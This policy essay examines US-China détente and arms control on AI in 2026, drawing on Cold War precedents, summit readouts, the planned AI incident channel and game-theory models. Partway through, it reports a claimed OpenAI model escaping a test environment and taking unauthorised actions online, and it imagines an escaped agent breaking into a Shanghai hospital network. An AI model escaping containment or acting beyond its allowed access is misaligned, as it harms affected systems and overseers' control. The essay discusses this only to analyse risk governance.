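# Can the Trump administration negotiate a meaningful détente with China on AI and arms control?

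## What détente and arms control would mean for AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and are also military rivals. In 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping have made AI a regular subject of their meetings. They met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Their third meeting this year was in Shenzhen on November 19 (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). In September they agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents (New Vision, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026) and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI in general.

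Both governments say that people must stay in charge of AI. China's account of the September talks used the phrase "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

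They agree on much less beyond that. Trump rejected global regulation of AI in the same week that Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already call the present state of relations a détente, but a fragile one, citing new US curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington. Whether a few summits can lead to lasting restraint depends partly on what would count as restraint, and most of the terms for describing it come from the Cold War.

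### The Cold War vocabulary

Détente, French for relaxation, is a lasting reduction of tension between rivals who remain rivals, usually supported by agreements and regular contact. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state who ran the policy toward the Soviet Union, explained it to the Senate in September 1974 in a statement now in the Ford Library (1974). He described a continuing process with no definite end point and four parts: written principles, political consultation, economic ties and arms control talks. He also warned against mistaking a friendlier Soviet tone for a change of policy. Summits at Geneva, Camp David and Glassboro had each produced a good mood that soon faded. He thought the 1970s were different because the relaxation had lasted longer and the two sides consulted more steadily. Kissinger was defending his own policy, and his warning has held up better than the policy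 itself, which was over by the end of the decade, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

Arms control is mutual restraint between adversaries on the kinds, numbers or uses of weapons, or of technology that serves as a weapon. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, collected the early definitions in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). The most widely used comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither side wants, reducing the cost and risk of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war occurs. Robert Bowie, writing in the same period, defined arms control as agreements that regulate some aspect of military capability or potential. A hotline for AI incidents would serve Schelling and Halperin's aims without regulating any military capability.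 Specialists call this a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding but leaves each side's forces unchanged.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it used teleprinters instead of telephones because both governments wanted their leaders to read messages carefully before replying. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war they used it almost two dozen times, partly to explain US fleet movements that Moscow might have mistaken for hostile.

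In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the US and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to give notice of dangerous exercises and to meet every year to review complaints. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure because it did not limit the size or weaponry of either fleet.

The same Moscow summit produced two arms agreements, negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The first, an interim agreement, was to last five years, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. It held the United States to its existing 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to its 1,618, and it capped submarine launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it did not cover bombers or warhead numbers, so both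 countries could still put several warheads on each missile. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, had no end date and limited each side to 200 interceptors against incoming missiles, later reduced to 100. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

Judgements of SALT I differ mainly in emphasis. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* calls it a modest first step that set a standard for later, verifiable cuts. An encyclopedia article, *SALT Treaties*, credits the talks with proving that adversaries can agree on limits, but adds that military technology outpaced those limits. This problem is relevant to AI, which is developing much faster than missile technology did.

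### How AI differs from missiles

The 1972 agreements covered purely military equipment that governments owned and that stayed where they put it. AI fits that pattern badly. A frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) can write software, help a biologist and look for weaknesses in a bank's network. A government cannot give up the model's dangerous abilities and keep the rest, the way it can scrap a missile and keep its space rockets.

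Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, sees a Cold War parallel in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025). He compares the shared fear of an accidental nuclear launch with the shared fear of advanced AI that acts in ways its makers did not intend. But he says many of the uses that frighten each government, such as finding unknown software flaws for a cyberattack or disrupting an enemy's own AI, also have military or intelligence value, so he expects neither country to renounce them.

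Private companies do most AI development, so a president who promises restraint depends on them to carry it out. Charlie Andrade, a politics student at the University of Kansas, counts perhaps two dozen frontier organisations across both countries in his China Focus prize essay, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). He finds the small number encouraging because Washington could summon the heads of twenty AI laboratories by name, whereas it faced tens of thousands of exporters when it tried to steer trade. Having fewer companies to deal with does help, but it does not guarantee that they will comply. Andrade himself cites the Pentagon's ban on Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, after the company insisted on guarantees about military use.

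Copying is another problem. Some developers, including leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and no treaty could recall it. Andrade treats this as the most worrying trend because governments can hardly monitor such a model once it is released.

AI also changes quickly. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that models change even after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. A five-year freeze like the one in SALT I would cover several generations of AI. Terms that name a particular model or test score would be out of date within months, so it would be better for an agreement to regulate conduct or set up a standing body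 to revise its terms. All of these features also make it harder for each side to check what the other is doing.

### A scale of agreements

"A deal on AI" could mean anything from a yearly meeting to foreign inspectors in a data centre. The scale below separates the possibilities. None of the illustrative examples in its right-hand column describes an agreement in force.

| Step | What the two governments do | US-Soviet example | A possible AI version |
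|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regular talks | Officials meet on a schedule | SALT negotiations, from 1969 | Sessions on how each side tests frontier models |
| 2. A channel with agreed triggers | They name the events that require a message | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, from 1988 | Prompt notice when an AI agent breaks into foreign systems |
| 3. Shared declared rules | They adopt the same written rule of conduct | Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | No AI system may decide to use a nuclear weapon |
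| 4. Reciprocal limits that each side can observe | Each caps something the other can see from outside | SALT I freeze on missile silos, 1972 | A ceiling on the largest data centres |
| 5. Limits with inspection | Each accepts caps and admits inspectors | START I, 1991 | Inspectors count the chips in a data centre |

The steps are ordered by how much each requires of a government, but rivals can take them in a different order. Washington and Moscow, for example, had a hotline six years before they began SALT. Talks and channels only build confidence, while declared rules can be either confidence-building measures or arms control. The naval rules of 1972 built confidence but did not limit the size of either fleet. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be a weak form of arms control, because it restricts how weapons are used.

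China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998, so another line for AI adds little unless the two sides agree which incidents trigger a message and who must answer. The risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 worked this way, handling notifications that other agreements required, whereas use of the leaders' hotline was optional. One side can also stop answering, as North Korea did with South Korea's calls from February 2016 until January 2018, according to the Arms Control Association.

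### When an agreement is meaningful

An agreement at any point on the scale can be empty. It is more likely to be meaningful if both governments commit to the same written terms, at least one behaves differently afterwards, the agreement outlasts a quarrel or a change of leader, and each side has some way to check on the other.

The Incidents at Sea agreement does well on all four. The naval historian David Winkler describes its hardest test in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). In April 1980, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days near the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that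 the Soviets could then claim the United States had breached the accord, and that the review existed so that each side could raise violations. His argument prevailed, and the Americans went to Moscow in May, where they declined the lavish outings and made their complaints.

The reviews continued under President Ronald Reagan. In 1983 his navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, the Soviets stopped it, and that US pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers in return. The evidence for better behaviour rests heavily on Lehman, who had reason to praise his own service's diplomacy but, as a hawk in a hawkish administration, little reason to flatter the Soviet navy.

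SALT I shows the limits of such tests. It had exact written terms, each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and its ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, yet both countries kept adding warheads. A real agreement can still let the main competition continue, and that seems the more likely danger for AI because the technology offers so many routes to an advantage.

Others judge success differently. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, said in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* that the real test of the first official US-China talks on AI would be whether they continued. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, wanted more, and called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Singer thinks a grand bargain leading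 to broad détente in AI is neither realistic nor desirable, and would reject any trade of advanced chips for Chinese safety promises, however well drafted. He thinks the two governments should talk narrowly about extreme risks, starting with how to test for them.

### The starting point: Geneva and Lima

The United States and China had already held talks on AI before Trump returned to office. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign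 ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The ministry's published account of the meeting, translated by Geopolitechs, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government named its defence ministry among the participants.

In separate accounts of the talks, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against US "restrictions and pressure", as PBS reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). China also wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI. Singer attributes the failure to mismatched delegations. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who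 hoped to loosen export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The record only partly supports him. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation and its readout included the protest over restrictions, but China's technical ministries also attended. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, concluded in a 2024 analysis that no one could separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office, so Geneva did not meet even Toner's modest standard.

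The leaders got further when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. China's assent was new, since the United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, and Scharre had pointed out in May 2024 that China's military had made no such pledge.

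Andrade argues that the Lima agreement was more than Washington and Beijing had managed on any other common problem for a decade and a half. That is too generous, since Sullivan listed progress on climate and counternarcotics in the same briefing. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan also acknowledged that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He described the agreement as a good place to start. Lima therefore belongs among the declared rules on the scale, because it produced no identifiable change in behaviour and provided no means of checking compliance. It also covered only one decision. For every other military use of AI, the two leaders stressed only the need to develop the technology in "a prudent and responsible manner".

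## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since October 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he inherited the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and an AI dialogue that had met once. He and Xi have since met four times and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The early meetings focused on trade. AI came up later, mostly through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and much of what the public knows about those discussions comes from his interviews and speeches.

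### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met at Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, to settle a trade dispute. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, drop its export controls on rare earths (metals used in electronics and weapons) and end its retaliation against American chip companies. Within days, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. Hegseth said afterwards that the two militaries would open new channels "to de-conflict and de-escalate" any problems, as Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025) reported, citing CNN.

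Trump planned to visit China in early April, but the war with Iran delayed the trip until May, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. On the first day of talks in Beijing, Xi proposed a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations press briefing *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit* thought this was the summit's most interesting line. The moderator added that neither government had yet published its own account of the second day's meetings, so analysts had to rely on interviews with American officials.

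The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on May 17. In it, the two presidents agree to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The White House did not give the phrase that meaning. The phrase heads a list that covers Iran's nuclear programme, 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef. The list also includes two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

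It does not mention AI. Bessent announced the AI talks on the business channel CNBC. According to Semafor, he said they would cover "best practices" for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors". Semafor also found opinion in Washington divided on whether such talks would help or backfire. Yet the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's most important results, perhaps even first. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

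### The first AI talks, inside a trade round

Turning Bessent's announcement into a meeting took four months. On July 21, Reuters reported plans for the dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Nine days later, as relations were souring, Bessent spoke with the Chinese side to prepare. A source familiar with the talks complained in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) that China "has continued to escalate and cause chaos", and warned of consequences. The plan survived that quarrel, which counts modestly in its favour.

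Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who oversees economic relations with the United States, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. On Sunday, September 20, Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that he wanted to go "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, Associated Press). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, and Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

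Chinese officials were much vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". On September 24 a *New York Times* journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency line for AI safety incidents. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied it. He pointed to what China had already published about the trade talks and suggested asking the department responsible, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

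The department in question was probably the commerce ministry, which told reporters the same day that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) specifies that it was the first under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, held during that mechanism's eighth round. American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, but security officials and diplomats led those talks, while the officials who negotiate tariffs lead the new ones.

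This arrangement has the advantage that Bessent and He meet often, have their presidents' trust and had already held eight rounds of talks, whereas the Geneva group never met again. But they are not specialists in AI or military risk, and their talks also cover tariffs and rare earths, so either side can easily demand concessions on one issue in return for progress on another. Keeping chip controls off the AI agenda reduced that danger but did not remove it, because the same two men discuss both.

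Outside experts cautiously welcomed the proposal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) found that specialists saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both countries are vulnerable, but expected mistrust and competition to hinder it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the agreement to keep talking mattered in itself and that other countries might copy the mechanism.

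### Washington: two texts, side by side

Xi's state visit lasted from September 23 to 25. At the White House on September 24, he told Trump that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI without putting up defences against each other. He also wanted them to continue the AI dialogue, work together to prevent misuse of the technology and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep discussing it and cooperate more. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reports both leaders' remarks.

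Trump described the same meetings differently. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports that he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. The Chinese-language account has Trump endorsing cooperation, so neither account is much use as evidence of what the other leader thinks.

The written results are better evidence. On September 25, before either government had published them, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late that night, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on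 September 26. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
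| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably drafted them together. That is an improvement on Geneva, after which each government published its own complaints. China had also now agreed in writing to set up the channel, which settled the question Guo had avoided two days earlier. Two days after publication, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

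Even the difference over the name bears on how far to trust later American claims. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's eight points include no such agreement, and the ministry still wrote "AI" in the sentence that sets up the dialogue. Xi may have nodded politely at the new term, or Chinese officials may have seen no reason to adopt it.

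The difference in dates matters more, because China's text places the exchange in November, while the American text says "by November", which an earlier meeting could also satisfy. Neither government specified who would take part or whether the exchange had to be a separate session, so a conversation about AI between the presidents at Shenzhen could arguably count.

The last item on China's list is an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Hegseth had announced new military channels almost eleven months earlier, so progress has been slow. The list also describes the relationship as one of strategic stability based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", while the American text of May mentioned only fairness and reciprocity. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reported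 that the two presidents had agreed to the longer wording over tea at the White House. By November Bessent was speaking of "balance and reciprocity". These phrases convey the tone of the relationship but commit neither government to any particular conduct.

### November: a speech, a summit and an interview

On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American agenda had grown since May, when it concerned keeping models away from non-state actors. Washington added warnings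 about incidents in September, and Bessent's speech added how each country tests its own models. Bessent was describing what he expected, however, and China had published nothing beyond "risks and benefits".

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the Board of Trade and American farmers.

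Three accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI followed, and they do not fit together neatly.

Trump said that he and Xi saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews reported that he also warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation. He may want rules between the two governments but no new domestic rules for their companies, which would be consistent with both remarks, though he has not said so.

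Xi called for AI to remain under human control, much as he had in September. The phrase could apply to AI in a company's laboratory, a factory or a weapon, and it leaves open what a person must be able to do to be in control.

Bessent was more specific on November 20, when, back from China, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne. He listed this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

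His two versions would have very different effects. Some warships carry defences that can fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. If AI controlled such a system, a rule about "any" military decision could forbid it to fire on its own. A rule about "major" operations would probably allow it, along with most uses of drones, and would forbid something that no government is known to want, such as a machine starting a war. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may have little control.

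No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Bessent's phrasing on CNBC ("when it says that both sides agree") could refer to a document, but neither government has published one. The talks lasted an hour, through interpreters, with Iran and trade also on the agenda. That left little time to draft a rule on military AI, so officials would have had to prepare any text beforehand. Without a shared text, a Chinese general and an American general could in good faith have different understandings of what the presidents agreed to. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons covered far less, but the White House published its text the same day.

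Bessent has no evident reason to invent the agreement, and it fits what Xi says in public. It is more likely that Bessent made a general exchange about human control sound like a rule. The episode involving the name "super intelligence" suggests that this administration sometimes describes China as agreeing to more than China says it did.

### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the year's most practical result. It is supposed to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a prompt explanation could keep the victim from mistaking an accident for a deliberate strike.

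Prescott cites one such accident. OpenAI announced in September that it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped from a secure test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. By the dates he cites, the escape happened on or around the weekend when Bessent and He were meeting in New York.

If a similar agent escaped from an American company's laboratory and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the company would have to notice and tell the US government. An official would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report to Beijing. If it was, the official would have to reach the right person there and explain what the agent could do, perhaps before anyone fully understood it. The Chinese side would have to judge whether the warning was honest, protect its networks, and respond with questions, an offer of help or a protest.

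Neither government has published rules for using the channel. In September Berkowitz could not establish what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that both questions were still unanswered, and that no official had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The US proposal referred to incidents that "could affect national security", but that threshold is hard to apply. For example, a model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software could affect the security of every country, and the government that owns the model might prefer to keep the flaw secret.

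Prescott summarises two news reports from September on how far the plan had got. According to Politico, the channel might amount to an understanding that Bessent and He would pick up their phones in a crisis. According to WIRED, officials had a more formal system in mind, but Trump had not approved it and China had been "noncommittal". In the joint wording of September 25 and 26, both governments agree to establish a channel, which goes further than WIRED's account. The wording does not show which of the two designs they agreed to.

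Little seems to have changed since. In his speech on November 10, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, and the next day EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described it as a plan. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working, named a contact office or reported a test message.

A telephone link between two senior officials would be better than nothing. Bessent and He know each other, and either could reach his president within minutes. But the link would lapse if one of them left office or if a trade dispute soured their relationship, and neither could judge a technical warning without help. Washington and Moscow eventually added staffed centres to their own hotline. The Asia Society considers the bureaucracies the main obstacle. It argues that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds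 and authorise a response, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". It adds that the United States replaces many senior officials every four years, so even a working arrangement may not last after the people who built it leave.

### Where the results fall on the scale

On the five-step scale of agreements, most of the results sit at the bottom or just short of the next step.

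| Result | Place on the scale | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SI/AI Dialogue (September) | Step 1, regular talks, if it continues | A confirmed second session and a schedule |
| Incident channel (September) | Short of step 2, a channel with agreed triggers | Triggers, staff and a procedure after an alert |
| Memorandum on military crises (promised in September) | Could reach step 2, though not specifically for AI | A concluded text |
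| Human involvement in military AI (November) | Short of step 3, shared declared rules | The same written words from both governments |
| Reciprocal limits, with or without inspection | Steps 4 and 5 | Any announced agreement |

The statement on military AI is the hardest to place on the scale. If the two governments wrote it down, it would be a weak form of arms control and would cover much more than the promise about nuclear weapons made in Lima. So far it rests on one minister's account of a private conversation. "Strategic stability" does not belong on the scale, because it describes a relationship without requiring any specific act.

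As of December 5, there appears to be no public report that the AI dialogue met in November as a separate session. It may have met privately, or the two governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange. If not, the dialogue has missed its first meeting date.

### A normal first stage, or ceremony

Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment gave the harshest verdict on the Washington summit. He described a red carpet, a tour of Trump's ballroom construction site, a ceremonial tea and a state dinner where the heads of American technology companies sat with Xi but negotiated nothing. At the time, those companies were disclosing new cases of AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The dialogue and the channel had been announced before the summit, and in his view the presidents added no detail to either. If a worse incident occurs before the two governments act, he argues,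 the summit will be remembered as a "fatal blunder" in which they "chose ceremony over action".

Prescott thinks that even without a treaty, parallel steps could reduce the danger, with each country acting at home on a common understanding. Trump could have taken such steps without Xi's signature but spent the week rejecting controls on AI, which makes Prescott's criticism harder to dismiss as impatience. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the same contrast, with officials discussing safety measures in private while the president dismissed them in public.

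Others think Prescott's standard is wrong for a first meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo agrees that it is not one, but hopes the two governments will define red lines for cyber operations, biological threats and military escalation. Brookings thinks even that is too much to expect in the next phase, and would settle for regular contact between technical experts in the main government agencies. On this view, the useful work is routine and mostly out of public sight, so the two presidents' announcements are a poor way to judge it.

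Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw a change of method in September. In ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), he pointed to the emphasis on working-level contact, talks between the armed forces and crisis management, and read it as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Cold War history gives this reading some support. The US-Soviet hotline also came well before any talks on limits, so a thin start does not rule out further agreements.

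But Wang's case depends on the working groups doing their work, and the evidence for that is much better in trade than in AI. The Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed to in May, held its first meeting, by video, on November 13, and its working group on agriculture is due to meet for the first time soon, according to China's commerce ministry. The AI dialogue has had one known session, during a trade round, and the incident channel has no known staff. Trump seems to put his faith in the two leaders instead. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." He meant it warmly, but an arrangement that works only while both men hold office fails a basic test of a meaningful agreement.

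Prescott therefore better describes what existed at the end of September, and little published since then changes that. The view that this is a normal first stage is a reasonable forecast, because two rivals that had stopped discussing AI altogether now have agreed wording and senior officials assigned to the subject. The case for it would become much stronger if experts from the two countries met a second time, or if the governments published identical wording on military AI.

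The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on December 14 and 15. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend, and Kolinichenko's *Трамп* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News the two would meet. China's September list had already recorded that each president intended to attend the other's summit. As early as July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had stripped down the G20 agenda and regarded the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

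The presidents will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires on January 10, less than four weeks after they meet.

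## What game theory says an arms control agreement needs

No court can make Washington or Beijing keep its promises about AI, so each government will keep them only if it expects to do better than by breaking them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when that is likely. Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, applied this thinking to weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), written with Morton Halperin. The book bases its definition of arms control on the interests that enemies share.

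*The Future of Arms Control*, published in *Operations Research*, describes military preparations and even war as "nonzero-sum", meaning that both sides can gain or lose together. But a shared interest does not guarantee cooperation. Sometimes each side would keep its word if it could count on the other, and sometimes each would rather cheat. The two games below show these cases with illustrative payoffs.

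### When trust is the obstacle

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
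| **The US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries hold back, each gets 4. A country that races while the other holds back gets only 3, so neither gains by cheating on a partner that holds back. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing, while racing guarantees it at least 2, so racing is safer. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, it expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back should still race.

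The threshold depends on the payoffs. The more a country loses by holding back alone, the more confident it must be that the other will hold back too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same game, which lower the threshold to 1/2.

China faces the same calculation, so each government also has to consider how far the other trusts it. Talks can build that trust even if they produce no limits, and so can a rule that both governments publish in the same words. Bessent's interview about human involvement in military decisions does much less to build Chinese trust, since Beijing has not published a matching statement.

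### When cheating pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to make two countries hold back, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. For example, each country might get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing then gets a country 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Two countries that play once will therefore both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

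Cooperation becomes possible if the game repeats, because a country that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that both countries must care enough about the future (the "shadow of the future") and that each must be able to tell whether the other is cooperating.

These requirements fit into one formula. Call the temptation to cheat T (5), the reward for mutual restraint R (3) and the punishment of a mutual race P (1). Suppose a cheat goes unseen for k periods, after which both countries race for good. Let d be the weight a country gives to the next period compared with this one. A country that complies gets 3 in every period, while a cheat gets 5 for k periods and 1 from then on. Adding up the two streams of payoffs, compliance is at least as good when

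d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

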